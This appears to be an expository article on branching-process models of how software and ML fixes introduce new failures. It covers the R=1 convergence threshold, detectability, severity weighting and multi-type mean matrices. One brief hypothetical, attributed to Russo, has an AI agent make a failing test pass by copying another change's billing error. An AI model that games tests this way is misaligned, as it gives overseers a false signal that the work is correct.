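# Branching-process models of fix-induced failures and the threshold for convergence

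## Fixes that cause new failures, and what it means for fixing to converge

A fix-induced failure is a failure caused by fixing a different one. A programmer who repairs one part of a large program can break another part without noticing, and a team that retrains a machine-learning model to stop one kind of bad output can introduce another kind. Researchers at IBM were already describing this problem in large programs in 1971. Because every patch may create more work, the process of finding and patching failures might never end.

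One way to study whether fixing converges is to use a branching process, a mathematical model of a population in which each member leaves a random number of offspring. Here the members are failures, and their offspring are the new failures caused by fixing them. Whether the population dies out depends mainly on the average number of offspring per member, with a threshold of one.

### Terms

A *failure* is a way a system behaves wrongly, together with the defect that causes it. Failures are counted by defect, so one defect that draws forty complaints is one failure, and two defects that produce the same error message are two. A *fix* is a change someone makes to remove a known failure, whether to code, training data, a reward (the score that training pushes a model to raise) or model weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). A failure is *fix-induced* if it would not exist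 without the fix. Failures that arrive with new features, new uses or new training are *fresh failures*.

The *reproduction ratio*, R, is the mean number of new failures that one fix introduces, including any that nobody finds. The *observed ratio* includes only the new failures that someone finds and traces back to the fix during a study. R determines whether the failures die out, but researchers can measure only the observed ratio.

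### Four things that look like a new failure after a fix

Suppose an online shop's checkout page crashes whenever a customer enters a foreign postcode. A programmer rewrites the address check, the shop releases the change, and a week later another complaint comes in. The new complaint could have several different causes.

The fix may have been incomplete, so that Dutch postcodes now work but Irish ones still crash the page. It may have caused a regression, for example if the new, laxer check accepts domestic postcodes with a missing digit, which the old check refused. It may also have unmasked an older failure, such as a shipping calculator that has always charged the domestic rate for foreign orders, though none had reached it before the fix. Or the complaint may have nothing to do with postcodes. For example, the shop may always have applied a discount code twice when a customer pressed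 the back button, but nobody noticed until this week.

All four look the same from the outside, because in each case a fix went out and then a failure turned up. Only the regression is fix-induced in the strict sense, and only regressions count towards R. Programmers often use "regression" more loosely, for anything that used to work and has stopped working, including damage from a new feature or from an upgrade to the underlying machine. Damage from those two sources counts as a fresh failure here.

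A threshold of exactly one assumes that every fix removes the failure it targets. An incomplete fix leaves that failure on the list and adds nothing to R, but it still counts as a fix. If one fix in ten is incomplete, ten fixes remove nine failures, so the list shrinks only if those ten fixes introduce fewer than nine new ones.

Some old evidence suggests that hurried teams produce incomplete fixes. In *A model of large program development*, Belady and Lehman (1976) studied successive releases of OS/360, IBM's operating system for System/360 computers. They found that releases on which programmers worked faster also tended to need changes in a larger share of the system, and took this to mean that maintenance teams were removing symptoms rather than causes. They conceded that the correlation was not conclusive, because they had computed both quantities from related measurements, but said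 that several participants and observers had independently confirmed the deduction.

An unmasked failure was already in the system before the fix, so the list of known failures grows by one but the true number stays the same. The fix changed the failure's *detectability* (d), the probability that anyone ever finds it once the system is in use. Belady and Lehman built masking into their model of maintenance by assuming that errors lie in layers, so that someone has to repair one before anyone can detect the next. Although an unmasked failure counts as old, its harm can start with the fix. While the checkout crashed, the wrong shipping rate cost the shop nothing, but now the shop loses money on every foreign order.

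The coincidental find also belongs to the original stock, or to the fresh failures if it came in with a new feature. One should expect plenty of these. Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, passed on an observation by Betty Campbell of MIT's Laboratory for Nuclear Science about the life of a software release. Bug reports settle down after the first months and then begin to climb again, which Campbell put down to users who had become skilled enough to exercise the new features fully. Any fix that happened to go out just before the climb would look guilty. (Brooks remarked in a note that his experienced friends were about evenly split on whether the curve ever comes down again.)

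Campbell also noticed that bugs solved in earlier releases tend to reappear in a new one. If a later fix undid the earlier one, the bug is a regression and counts against the later fix. If somebody built the new release from an old copy of the code, no fix brought the bug back, so it counts as a fresh failure. In *The Characteristics of Large Systems*, Belady and Lehman expected the damage to compound when several groups repair different faults at the same time. A failure that appears only when two fixes are both present counts once.

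Running the failing input on the version from before the fix can separate some of these cases. The failure is a regression if the old version handled the input correctly, and it predates the fix if the old version failed in the same way. This works for the missing digit and the discount code but not for masking, because the old version crashes before it can charge a foreign order the wrong shipping rate. Someone who compares the versions carelessly will therefore count some unmasked failures as regressions and overstate the ratio, while undetected regressions lower the estimate.

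### Why the average has to stay below one

Each fix removes one failure and introduces an average of R new ones. Patching ends only if R is less than one.

If there are 100 known failures and every five fixes introduce one new failure on average, then R is 0.2. Fixing the 100 introduces 20 new failures, fixing those introduces 4, and fixing the 4 introduces an average of 0.8, which usually means one more or none. The total averages 125 fixes (the starting number divided by 1 − R), a quarter more than if fixes caused no new failures.

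The number of fixes needed rises steeply as R approaches one. With one new failure for every two fixes, the same 100 failures take 200 fixes, and with nine for every ten, they take 1,000. When each fix introduces exactly one new failure on average, every round of 100 fixes leaves about 100 more to do. With six new failures for every five fixes, the 100 failures become 120, then 144, and about 619 after ten rounds. The value R = 1 is the *convergence threshold*. A process is *subcritical* below it and *supercritical* above it.

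The condition applies to the average number of new failures per fix, so not every fix has to be clean. If nineteen fixes are harmless and a twentieth breaks four things, R is 0.2, the same as when every fifth fix causes one new failure. The work can also end even if any fix might break something. Belady and Lehman came close to concluding the opposite when they assumed that teams inject errors with a probability above zero and wrote that this alone would imply "a continuous need for change", even in a fixed environment. That doesn't follow, because a probability of 0.2 is above zero, and at that rate the 100 failures are gone after about 125 fixes.

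The figure of 125 assumes, for simplicity, that someone eventually finds every new failure, each fix works, a fix to a fix is no riskier than any other, and nobody adds features in the meantime.

### Three meanings of "converge"

When people say that a process of finding and fixing failures converges, they may mean that the list of known failures empties, that the true number of failures falls to zero, or that the expected harm from the remaining failures falls to an acceptable level. The list can empty while undiscovered failures remain and their expected harm is still unacceptable.

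Suppose a system has 100 failures, all of them known. Every four fixes introduce five new failures, so R is 1.25 and the process is supercritical. But the new failures are hard to see, and the team finds only one in five. Each fix therefore adds an average of only 0.25 failures to the list of known failures, and the list empties after about 133 fixes. By then the fixes have introduced about 167 failures, of which about 133 remain undetected, so the system has more failures than when the team began.

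An empty list of failures therefore depends partly on how people searched for them. Belady and Lehman argued that tests can't show that a system is free of faults, because the people who design them cannot foresee every way in which users will run it. After release, users run the system in new configurations and use it in new ways, which brings more faults to light. For the same reason, nobody can confirm that the true number of failures in a large program has reached zero, even if it has.

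Expected harm depends on how much each remaining failure matters and how often users run into it. A *severity weight* is a positive number that measures how much one failure of a given kind matters. A program with a thousand misaligned buttons may be acceptable, but one with an undiscovered defect that deletes customer records is not, even if its list of known failures is empty. Harm can rise even when the number of failures falls. In the shipping-rate example, the fix removed a crash but exposed a loss. Whoever runs the system and the people it affects have to judge how much harm is acceptable, because a model of fixing can't determine that.

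Fresh failures complicate all three meanings, because an empty list of failures does not stay empty for long in a program that is still gaining features. One can still ask whether the chain of fixes that starts from a given batch of failures dies out.

### Belady, Lehman and Brooks

The worry that fixes cause new failures goes back to work at IBM. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) recounts that Meir Lehman carried out a confidential study of the company's programming in 1969, and that this study grew into a research field. Brooks later cited a talk on the dynamics of large programs that Lehman and his colleague L. A. Belady gave in October 1971.

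Belady and Lehman explained why software repairs go wrong by comparing them with hardware repairs. Replacing a worn part returns a machine to its original state. Software does not wear out, so a repair has to change what its designers left. Belady and Lehman argued that repair is therefore redesign, and can introduce errors as any design work can. They held that imperfect repair was inevitable and "will cause the creation of new problems". In their 1976 model, a team removes some faults and generates others in each interval, and the system is in a steady state when the two numbers are equal (R = 1).

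Brooks, who had led the development of OS/360, wrote *The Mythical Man-Month* for a wider audience. It describes the fundamental problem of program maintenance as the fact that fixing a defect "has a substantial (20-50 percent) chance of introducing another", so some of the progress is lost. Brooks gave two reasons for this. First, a defect shows up as a local failure but often has effects across the whole system, which a quick repair misses. Second, the person making the repair usually didn't write the code, and is often a junior programmer or a trainee. Brooks wrote that in theory programmers would have to rerun all earlier tests after every fix, and that in practice they have to come close to that, at great cost.

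If each bad fix introduces exactly one defect, Brooks's range corresponds to an R between 0.2 and 0.5, well below the threshold, and removing 100 defects would take between 125 and 200 fixes. Two steps forward and one back is the upper end of the range. But Brooks cited no source for the figure and did not describe any count of fixes. In a chapter for a later edition, *Propositions of The Mythical Man-Month: True or False?*, he called the assertions of the 1975 book "facts and rule-of-thumb-type generalizations from experience", and the 20 to 50 percent is best read as an experienced manager's rule of thumb.

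Brooks made a much gloomier claim in the same chapter of the 1975 book, under the heading "One Step Forward and One Step Back". Summarising Lehman and Belady, he wrote that repairs gradually destroy a program's structure and that more and more effort goes into flaws from earlier fixes, until "the fixing ceases to gain any ground". On this account, R starts below one and rises to one as the program ages.

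The evidence for the climb is indirect. Brooks reported that the number of modules (separately handled pieces of the program) affected by each release had grown exponentially. In the 1976 paper, Belady and Lehman found that an exponential curve and a quadratic one both fitted the data acceptably, and they chose the quadratic because it was simpler. On that curve, the share of modules that programmers handled per release rose from about 14 percent at the start to about 60 percent by the twentieth release. But this share includes modules changed to add features, and the paper's release data do not include a count of failures introduced by fixes. The analysis also used only 21 sets of observations, all from one operating system. Herraiz and colleagues found that later researchers disputed the general laws Lehman drew from this work, and that most of the apparent counterexamples came from free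 and open-source software.

Later accounts could make the early work sound firmer than it was. *Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 2001) credited Belady and Lehman with reporting that it was nearly impossible to add code to an aged system without introducing faults. In their 1976 model, however, Belady and Lehman assumed that change was imperfect.

Brooks's two claims have different consequences. If R stays between 0.2 and 0.5, side effects at most double the number of fixes, and the work ends. If every repair raises R a little, a program can spend years below the threshold and then cross it, after which more fixing makes things worse. Brooks thought that large programs do reach the point where fixing gains nothing, and that the only remedy then is a complete redesign.

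## The branching model and its threshold

At R = 0.2, a batch of 100 failures takes 125 fixes on average, but a particular batch may take more or fewer. Calculating this variation requires a model in which each fix causes a random number of new failures. The simplest is the Galton–Watson process, which Francis Galton and Henry Watson devised in the nineteenth century to study why family names die out. According to Harris's *The Theory of Branching Processes*, mathematicians neglected it for many years and later applied it to genes, neutrons and cosmic rays.

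### Building the process

The model starts with one failure, generation 0. A programmer fixes it, and the fix introduces a random number of new failures, X, which make up generation 1. Someone finds and fixes each of those, and the new failures from all these fixes make up generation 2. The chain ends at the first empty generation.

The probabilities for X are the same for every fix, and the outcome of one fix does not affect the outcome of any other. X has mean R and variance s², which is the average squared distance from the mean. The variance is large when most fixes are harmless and a few do a lot of damage.

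If one generation contains k failures, the next contains kR on average, so generation n has an average of Rⁿ failures. Roch (2023), in the probability textbook chapter *Branching processes*, treats this exponential growth or decline as the basic fact about the model.

The probability that generation n contains any failures is at most Rⁿ, because a nonempty generation contains at least one. At R = 0.2, fewer than one chain in a hundred reaches generation 3. At R = 0.9, the bound doesn't fall below one in a hundred until generation 44.

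Programmers usually take failures off a list in whatever order suits them rather than generation by generation, but the order doesn't affect the total number of failures. Each fix removes one failure from the list and adds X new ones, so the list shrinks by 1 − R per fix on average. Remco van der Hofstad's textbook, *Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, proves that counting this way gives the same total as counting by generations.

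### How many fixes a chain takes

Let T be the number of fixes in a chain that starts from one failure, including the fix for that failure. The average of T is the sum of the average generation sizes, 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) when R is below one.

The variance takes one more step. After the first fix, each of the X new failures starts a chain just like the original, so T is 1 plus the lengths of X independent chains. Write M for the average of T and V for its variance. The lengths of the later chains vary, and since there are R of them on average, they contribute RV. The number of later chains also varies, and each additional one adds M fixes on average, so this contributes s²M². Therefore

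V = RV + s²M², which gives V = s²/(1 − R)³.

Numerical results require a distribution for X. A common choice is the Poisson distribution, which fits a fix that could break any of a large number of things, each independently and with a small probability. Its variance equals its mean, so s² = R. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far a typical result lies from the average.

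| R | Average fixes, starting from 1 failure | Standard deviation | Average fixes, starting from 100 failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.6 | 125 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 200 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 87 | 2,000 | 872 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 995 | 10,000 | 9,950 |

At R = 0.2, a team with 100 failures can plan for 125 fixes and will be close. At R = 0.9, the standard deviation for a single chain is three times the average, because most chains are short and a few are very long. Roch's formula for the probability of each chain length implies that about 41 percent of chains at R = 0.9 end with the first fix, while about 4 percent run past fifty fixes and contain about half of all the fixes. A team that followed a dozen chains would probably see none of the long ones and would underestimate the work.

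The table also shows that the average number of fixes per initial failure rises steeply as R approaches one. Raising R from 0.2 to 0.25 increases the average from 1.25 to 1.33, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the average from 10 to 20. To see why, suppose that every fix introduces an extra 0.01 failures on average. A chain contains an average of 1/(1 − R) fixes, so it gains 0.01/(1 − R) failures, each of which starts another chain of 1/(1 − R) fixes. The extra work is therefore about 0.01/(1 − R)² fixes per initial failure, which is 0.016 at R = 0.2 and about one at R = 0.9.

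Russo (2026), in *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, applied the same formula to faults that spread from one unfinished code change to others that touch the same files. The average number of affected changes again rises from two at a ratio of 0.5 to ten at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99.

Near the threshold, a small error in measuring R causes a large error in the predicted number of fixes. If a team knows only that R lies between 0.85 and 0.95, the average number of fixes per failure could be from 7 to 20.

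### The probability that a chain ends

Above the threshold, the average number of failures grows without limit, but a chain can still end if the first few fixes happen to cause no new failures.

Let q be the probability that a chain starting from one failure ends. If the first fix introduces k new failures, then k separate chains all have to end, and the probability of that is qᵏ. Write p₀ for the probability that a fix introduces no new failures, p₁ for the probability that it introduces one, and so on. Then

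q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + …

The right-hand side is the *generating function* of X, written f(q). The value q = 1 always solves the equation because the probabilities add up to one. The remaining question is whether a smaller value also solves it.

On a graph, f starts at p₀, which is above zero as long as some fixes are clean. It curves upwards and reaches 1 at q = 1, where its slope is R. If R is below one, the curve stays above the diagonal line y = q until they meet at q = 1, the only solution, so the chain is certain to end. If R is above one, the curve is steeper than the diagonal at q = 1, so it lies below the diagonal just before that point. Because it started above the diagonal, it must have crossed it at a smaller value of q.

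Roch proves that the extinction probability is the smaller solution of q = f(q). The probability that generation 1 is empty is f(0), the probability that generation 2 is empty is f(f(0)), and so on. These probabilities rise towards the smaller solution and never pass it. For Poisson counts, f(q) = e^(−R(1 − q)). At R = 1.5 the sequence starts 0.22, 0.31, 0.36, 0.38 and converges to about 0.42. At R = 1.2 it converges to about 0.69.

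At R = 1.2, the chain started by a single failure eventually ends with probability 0.69. For a batch of 100 failures, the probability that every chain ends is 0.69¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 10¹⁶. Above the threshold, a large batch has a realistic chance of dying out only when R is very close to 1. At R = 1.01, a single chain ends with probability 0.98, and all 100 chains end about 14 percent of the time.

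Roch shows that, in a supercritical process, the chains that end behave exactly like chains in a subcritical one. For Poisson counts, the ratio of this subcritical process is R multiplied by q. At R = 1.5 it is about 0.63, and the chains that end take fewer than three fixes on average. Someone who studied only completed chains would therefore estimate R at about 0.63 and conclude that the process was safely below the threshold, although more than half of all chains never end.

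At R = 1.5, a chain of fixes rarely ends once it has grown long. A bound in *Random Graphs and Complex Networks* implies that fewer than one chain in a thousand reaches 100 fixes and then ends.

### Exactly at the threshold

When R is exactly one, the curve f touches the diagonal only at q = 1, so the chain is certain to end, unless every fix introduces exactly one new failure, in which case it never ends. But each generation contains one failure on average, so the average number of fixes is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite.

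An example shows how both can be true. Suppose the number of new failures each fix causes is the number of heads before the first tail in a series of fair coin tosses, which averages one. The probability that the chain is still going at generation n is 1/(n + 1). By generation 99, one chain in 100 survives, but the survivors average 100 failures in that generation, so the average over all chains is still one.

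The same thing happens with Poisson counts. At R = 1, about 37 percent of chains end with the first fix, about 8 percent run past 100 fixes and about 0.8 percent run past 10,000. Chains a hundred times longer are only ten times rarer, so the average length is infinite. No team makes infinitely many fixes, but a few very long chains will take up most of any budget for the work.

Belady and Lehman described a program as being in a steady state when a team removes and generates equal numbers of faults. Roch proves that in the branching model the number of failures either falls to zero or grows without limit. At R = 1, which corresponds to that balance, it falls to zero. A lasting steady state therefore requires failures from a source other than fixes.

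### Fresh failures

New features and new uses are one such supply. Suppose that fresh failures arrive at a constant average rate of a per week. The list of known failures may then be empty for a while, but never permanently. Each fresh failure starts its own chain, with an average of 1/(1 − R) fixes, so in the long run the team has to make an average of a/(1 − R) fixes per week. With ten fresh failures a week, that is 12.5 fixes at R = 0.2 and 100 at R = 0.9.

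With fresh failures arriving, a team with limited time needs more than an R below one. If it can make c fixes a week, it removes c failures, introduces Rc new ones and receives a fresh ones. Its list shrinks only if

R < 1 − a/c.

A team that receives ten fresh failures a week and can make 20 fixes needs R to be below 0.5 to keep up. At R = 0.6, its list grows by two failures a week on average, even though the chain from each fresh failure would end if the team had time to fix every failure in it. The team would find it hard to distinguish this from a supercritical process, because in both cases it works at full capacity and the list gets longer. But adding programmers would solve the problem at R = 0.6 and not at R = 1.2.

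Above the threshold, each fresh failure can start an endless chain. At R = 1.2, the probability that it does is about 31 percent, so a program with ten fresh failures a week has about a 98 percent chance of at least one endless chain starting in the first week.

### The share of failures that fixes cause

When a team fixes 100 failures at R = 0.2, its fixes introduce another 25 on average. Fix-induced failures are then 25/125 = 0.2 of the total, the same as R.

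Once a subcritical process has ended, the share of failures that are fix-induced equals the average number of new failures per fix, because every failure has had exactly one fix. This average is close to R when there are many fixes. On average, each initial failure leads to 1/(1 − R) failures including itself, of which 1/(1 − R) − 1 = R/(1 − R) are fix-induced, which is R times that total.

Epidemiologists count cases in the same way. *Characterizing superspreading potential of infectious disease* points out that in an outbreak that dies out, every case except the initial ones must come from another case in the same outbreak.

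The identity lets one estimate R without following fixes forward in time, by taking a sample of failures and finding the share that fixes caused. It also holds when fresh failures keep arriving at a steady rate, provided the team keeps up with them.

The fix-induced share of failures does not equal R while a large part of the work is unfinished. If a team has fixed its first 100 failures and found the 20 new ones but not yet fixed them, the share is 20 out of 120, or 17 percent, although R is 20 percent. The gap is much larger above the threshold, because a share cannot exceed 100 percent. At R = 1.5, the first 100 fixes introduce 150 new failures, which make up 60 percent of the 250 failures so far, so mistaking the share for R would give an R of 0.6.

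Calculating the share separately for each chain and then averaging also gives the wrong answer, because chains of length one, with a share of zero, count as much as long chains. For Poisson counts, this average is exactly half of R. The correct method is to pool all the failures and then divide.

*Inference of R 0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* uses the branching model to calculate the probability of every possible outbreak size for a disease that spreads only in short bursts. These probabilities are the basis for interpreting data on real outbreaks. The same method would work for the lengths of fix chains in software if someone recorded complete chains.

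### Which assumptions move the threshold

Several of the model's assumptions, including the Poisson distribution, affect only the speed of the process or the spread of its outcomes and leave the threshold at R = 1. If one fix in twenty breaks four things and the rest break nothing, R is 0.2 and the average chain takes 1.25 fixes, the same as for Poisson counts, but the standard deviation is about twice as large. Above the threshold, uneven damage also makes a chain more likely to end. If each fix has a 30 percent chance of breaking four things and otherwise breaks nothing, R is 1.2 and a single chain ends with probability 0.88, compared with 0.69 for Poisson counts.

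The time each fix takes doesn't affect the threshold either. Athreya and Ney describe how Richard Bellman and Harris extended the theory in 1948 to individuals that live for a random time before their offspring replace them. For software, that time is the delay between a failure's arrival and its fix. Doubling every delay makes a subcritical list take twice as long to empty and a supercritical one take twice as long to grow.

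Fixes can also succeed or fail together, for example when one tired programmer makes four in an evening. Crump (1968), in *Some generalized age-dependent branching processes*, studied populations in which siblings have similar lifespans and similar numbers of offspring. Averages add even when outcomes are related, so as long as each fix still introduces R failures on average, a chain still takes 1/(1 − R) fixes on average, although the number varies more from chain to chain.

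Interference between fixes is a more serious problem. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) describes the Galton–Watson process as "without any interaction or competition". Suppose a team releases 100 fixes at once, and each pair has a 1 percent chance of clashing and causing a new failure. There are 4,950 pairs, so clashes add about 50 failures, or 0.5 per fix. If R would otherwise be 0.6, it rises to 1.1. Releasing and checking the same fixes in batches of ten adds only about 0.05 per fix, which keeps R well below the threshold. Batch size can therefore determine whether fixing converges, but a team that measures R on isolated fixes won't detect this effect.

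Shared causes among failures mostly affect the measurement of R. If a fix breaks a date routine and twelve reports then print the wrong date, someone who counts twelve new failures instead of one will greatly overestimate R.

Russo gives a hypothetical example in which the damage does spread. A code change makes a billing period leave out its last day. An AI agent working on another function sees a test fail and makes it pass by copying the mistake, so its function now counts 30 days in March. Reverting the original change leaves the second function wrong, so the two failures need separate fixes.

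The model also assumes that every fix works. If a fix removes its target only with probability w, the threshold falls from one to w.

The model assumes that R is constant, but a fix to an earlier fix may be riskier than a first repair, perhaps because the code is now more tangled. If first repairs introduce an average of R₀ failures and all later ones introduce R, the average chain takes 1 + R₀/(1 − R) fixes. With R₀ = 0.2 and R = 0.9 that is 3 fixes, whereas a team that measured only first repairs would expect 1.25. A low R₀ does not guarantee that the chain will end, because that depends on R.

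Russo found a large gap of this kind in data on 33,105 code changes by AI agents. On average, a change picked at random overlapped with about 2.6 others, while one reached by following an overlap had about 108 further overlaps. Each overlap is an opportunity for a fault to spread, but Russo did not measure how often faults spread this way.

R can also vary from one round of fixing to the next. Whether the list shrinks then depends on the product of the ratios rather than their average. If R alternates between 0.5 and 1.8, its average is 1.15, but the list still shrinks because every two rounds multiply it by 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. R may also drift as the program changes, as Brooks feared, or as the people and tools doing the repairs change. Russo treats a fixed probability of spread as a simplification because an AI agent can respond differently after seeing new messages or test results, even without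 retraining.

Finally, the model assumes that every failure is found and that all failures are alike. An undetected failure gets no fix and so has no offspring. If some kinds of failure lead to riskier fixes than others, a plain average over all fixes may no longer show whether the process is above or below the threshold.

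## Weighting failures by severity and detectability

A list of known failures can empty while the true number rises, as the earlier example with R = 1.25 showed. If new failures have detectability d, each fix adds an average of Rd failures to the list, so the list empties whenever Rd is below one.

Suppose R is 1.5, d is 0.5 and a team starts with 100 known failures. Each fix introduces an average of 1.5 failures, of which the team finds 0.75, so the list empties after an average of 100/(1 − 0.75) = 400 fixes. Those fixes introduce 600 failures. The team finds and fixes 300 of them, and the 300 it misses leave the system with three times as many failures as it had at the start.

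In general, a team that starts with K known failures and empties its list leaves KR(1 − d)/(1 − Rd) undetected failures. This is more than K if R is above one and less than K if R is below one, whatever the value of d, so the threshold matters even to a team that finds few of its new failures.

Above the threshold, searching harder leaves more failures undetected because it leads to more fixes, and each fix adds more failures than it removes on average. At R = 1.5, a team that finds a quarter of its new failures makes 160 fixes and leaves 180 failures undetected, while a team that finds half makes 400 fixes and leaves 300 undetected. A team that finds more than two-thirds will probably never clear its list of known failures.

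### Why an empty list is weak evidence

Three teams could each start with 100 known failures, make 400 fixes and empty their lists, yet leave their systems in very different states.

| R | d | Observed ratio | Fixes | Failures left undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 400 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 400 | 300 |
| 3.75 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 400 | 1,200 |

With Poisson counts, the three lists have the same statistical properties, including the distribution of chain lengths, so no analysis of a list alone can tell the teams apart. If the number of new failures per fix is Poisson with mean R, and people find each one independently with probability d, the number they find is Poisson with mean Rd. *Inference of a Rumor's Source in the Independent Cascade Model* (2022) uses this rule, known as Poisson thinning, for rumours that pass from one person to the next with a fixed probability.

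*Information spreading in a large population of active transmitters and passive receivers* (2014) analyses a similar population, in which everyone lives forever but only a random fraction can reproduce. Births of fertile members follow the same kind of formula as births in a population where everyone is fertile.

Dividing the observed ratio by d gives an estimate of R, so an observed ratio of 0.75 means that R is below one only if people find more than three-quarters of new failures. *Gaussian approximations for fast Bayesian inference of partially observed branching processes* (2025) tests the effect of the assumed detection rate on a simulated epidemic in which observers recorded 75 percent of cases. Assuming a lower rate produced a higher estimate of the reproduction number from the same counts. Unrecorded patients still infect other people, so a growing epidemic shows up in the recorded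 cases. But undetected software failures start no chains, so they can accumulate while few new failures are recorded.

Evidence on detection rates is patchy. Wagner (2006), in *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, found that testing techniques caught about 50 percent of defects on average, with a range of 7 to 89 percent. Inspections, in which people read code or documents to look for defects, caught 34 percent on average. These figures are not estimates of d, because they describe single techniques, and several techniques followed by years of use will find more. They may also overstate what each technique catches, because unless researchers plant the defects themselves, they can count only those that somebody eventually found.

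A low count of known failures can even be a sign of more failures to come. According to *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, the modules with the most faults before release were among those with the fewest afterwards, and vice versa. This may be because testers had searched some modules more thoroughly than others, in which case a low count before release partly reflected less searching.

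A team can estimate d by planting failures and counting how many its testers find, although planted failures may be easier to find than real ones. *Characterizing Branching Processes from Sampled Data* (Murai, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2013) presents two methods for estimating offspring numbers from samples, because researchers can seldom count all the offspring. For software, a sample of known failures would not be enough, since it would leave out the hidden ones.

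### Several kinds of failure

Some fixes are riskier than others, and some of the failures they introduce matter more. To account for these differences, one can divide failures into kinds and write m_ij for the average number of new failures of kind j caused by fixing a failure of kind i. These averages form the *mean matrix*, M. In *Multi-type Galton-Watson processes in dynamical environments*, Morand (2026) credits Bartlett with introducing a two-type version of the model in 1946 and Kolmogorov and Dmitriev with the general theory in 1947.

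Here is an example with two kinds.

| Failure fixed | New minor failures | New severe failures |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Severe | 2 | 0.1 |

The process is subcritical even though fixing a severe failure introduces 2.1 failures on average, because 20 out of every 21 of those are minor, and fixing a minor failure introduces only 0.42 on average.

Suppose a batch contains 20 minor failures and one severe one. On average, fixing the minor failures introduces 8 minor and 0.4 severe failures, and fixing the severe one introduces 2 minor and 0.1 severe. The next generation therefore has 10 minor and 0.5 severe failures, which is the same mix at half the size. The generation after that is half the size again, with 5 minor and 0.25 severe failures.

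A mix that keeps its proportions from one generation to the next is an *eigenvector* of the matrix, and the factor by which it grows or shrinks is an *eigenvalue*. The largest eigenvalue of a mean matrix, its *spectral radius*, plays the role that R plays when all failures are alike. For two kinds it equals

½ [m₁₁ + m₂₂ + √((m₁₁ − m₂₂)² + 4m₁₂m₂₁)],

which in this example is ½(0.5 + √0.25) = 0.5.

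The largest eigenvalue determines the long-run behaviour because the mix of case types settles into stable proportions. Brouwer (2022), in *Why the Spectral Radius?*, illustrates this with a disease in which an adult infects an average of 1.58 adults and 0.14 children, and a child infects 0.84 adults and 1.72 children. Early growth depends on who was ill at the start, but the outbreak then approaches two adults for every child and doubles in each generation, so the spectral radius is 2. Brouwer also gives an example in which one type of case causes 1.2 new cases on average but the disease still dies out because the spectral radius is 0.8.

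Morand states the classical theorem that extinction is certain if the spectral radius is at most one, and that chains have a positive probability of surviving forever if it is above one. The theorem assumes that each kind of failure can eventually lead to every other kind, and it excludes the case in which every fix introduces exactly one failure. If some kinds can never lead to others, the outcome also depends on the starting batch, because a dangerous kind may never appear.

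The formula for the average number of fixes in a chain, 1/(1 − R), also extends to several kinds of failure, where it becomes I + M + M² + … = (I − M)⁻¹. Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the example, this gives the following averages, which include the fix for the initial failure.

| Initial failure | Fixes to minor failures | Fixes to severe failures | All fixes |
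|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1.8 | 0.04 | 1.84 |
| Severe | 4 | 1.2 | 5.2 |

A batch of 100 minor and 10 severe failures therefore takes 220 minor and 16 severe fixes on average. The formula works only below the threshold. Above it, the inverse can still exist but contains negative numbers of fixes.

### What severity weights do

Severity weights do not affect the convergence threshold, because they do not change how many failures a fix introduces.

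Weights do determine the total harm. Suppose each failure does harm equal to its weight before someone fixes it, with a weight of 1 for minor failures and 10 for severe ones. A minor failure then leads to a total harm of 1.8 × 1 + 0.04 × 10 = 2.2, and a severe one to 4 × 1 + 1.2 × 10 = 16. For the batch of 100 minor and 10 severe failures, the total is 380. Raising the weight of severe failures to 1,000 would increase the total to 16,220, but the team would still make 236 fixes and the spectral radius would still be 0.5.

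Weights also provide a simple test for convergence. The process converges if each kind of failure can be given a fixed positive weight such that fixing any failure introduces less weight, on average, than it removes. With weights of 1 for minor failures and 10 for severe ones, fixing a minor failure introduces an average weight of 0.4 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.6, which is 0.6 times the weight removed. Fixing a severe failure introduces an average weight of 2 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 3, which is 0.3 times the weight removed. Both ratios are below one, so the process converges.

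The test works because the total weight falls by at least 40 percent in each generation on average. The weights of all generations therefore add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times the starting weight. The batch of 110 failures starts with a weight of 200, so the total harm is at most 500. The exact figure is 380.

A process can converge and still fail the test with some weights. The example fails if both weights are 1, because the ratios are then 0.42 and 2.1. But whenever the spectral radius is below one, some set of weights will pass. A severe weight of 5 makes both ratios exactly 0.5, and any severe weight between about 2.2 and 30 passes. Okada and Nishiura (2026), in *Computing the final epidemic size distributions of a multi-type Galton-Watson process*, used the same weighted ratio in a proof about epidemic sizes, and also chose the weights to suit the matrix.

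Weights chosen for the test don't have to match anyone's view of severity, but if they do, the ratios also show whether a fix is worth making. With a severe weight of 1,000, fixing a minor failure removes 1 unit of potential harm and introduces an average of 20.4. A known failure that nobody fixes has no offspring, just like an undetected one. So although the process converges, the team might do better to leave minor failures alone unless it can catch the severe ones before they do damage.

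The test requires positive weights, because failures with zero weight could multiply without affecting the total. The weights must also be fixed, because a team that keeps downgrading its failures can make the total weight fall while the number of failures rises.

### How one average can mislead

A single average over all fixes can be below one even if the process is supercritical. Suppose a program has ten modules of equal size, one of them badly tangled. Fixing a failure in the tangled module introduces three new failures on average, while fixing one elsewhere introduces 0.2. Because so much of the program depends on the tangled module, half of all new failures occur there, whichever module was fixed.

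If 100 failures are spread evenly over the modules, 10 are in the tangled one. Fixing all 100 introduces 30 + 18 = 48 new failures. Because 24 of these are in the tangled module, the next three generations have about 77, 123 and 197 failures, growing each time by a factor of about 1.6, the spectral radius. The team might wrongly expect to finish after about 192 fixes if it relied on the first generation's average of 0.48 new failures per fix.

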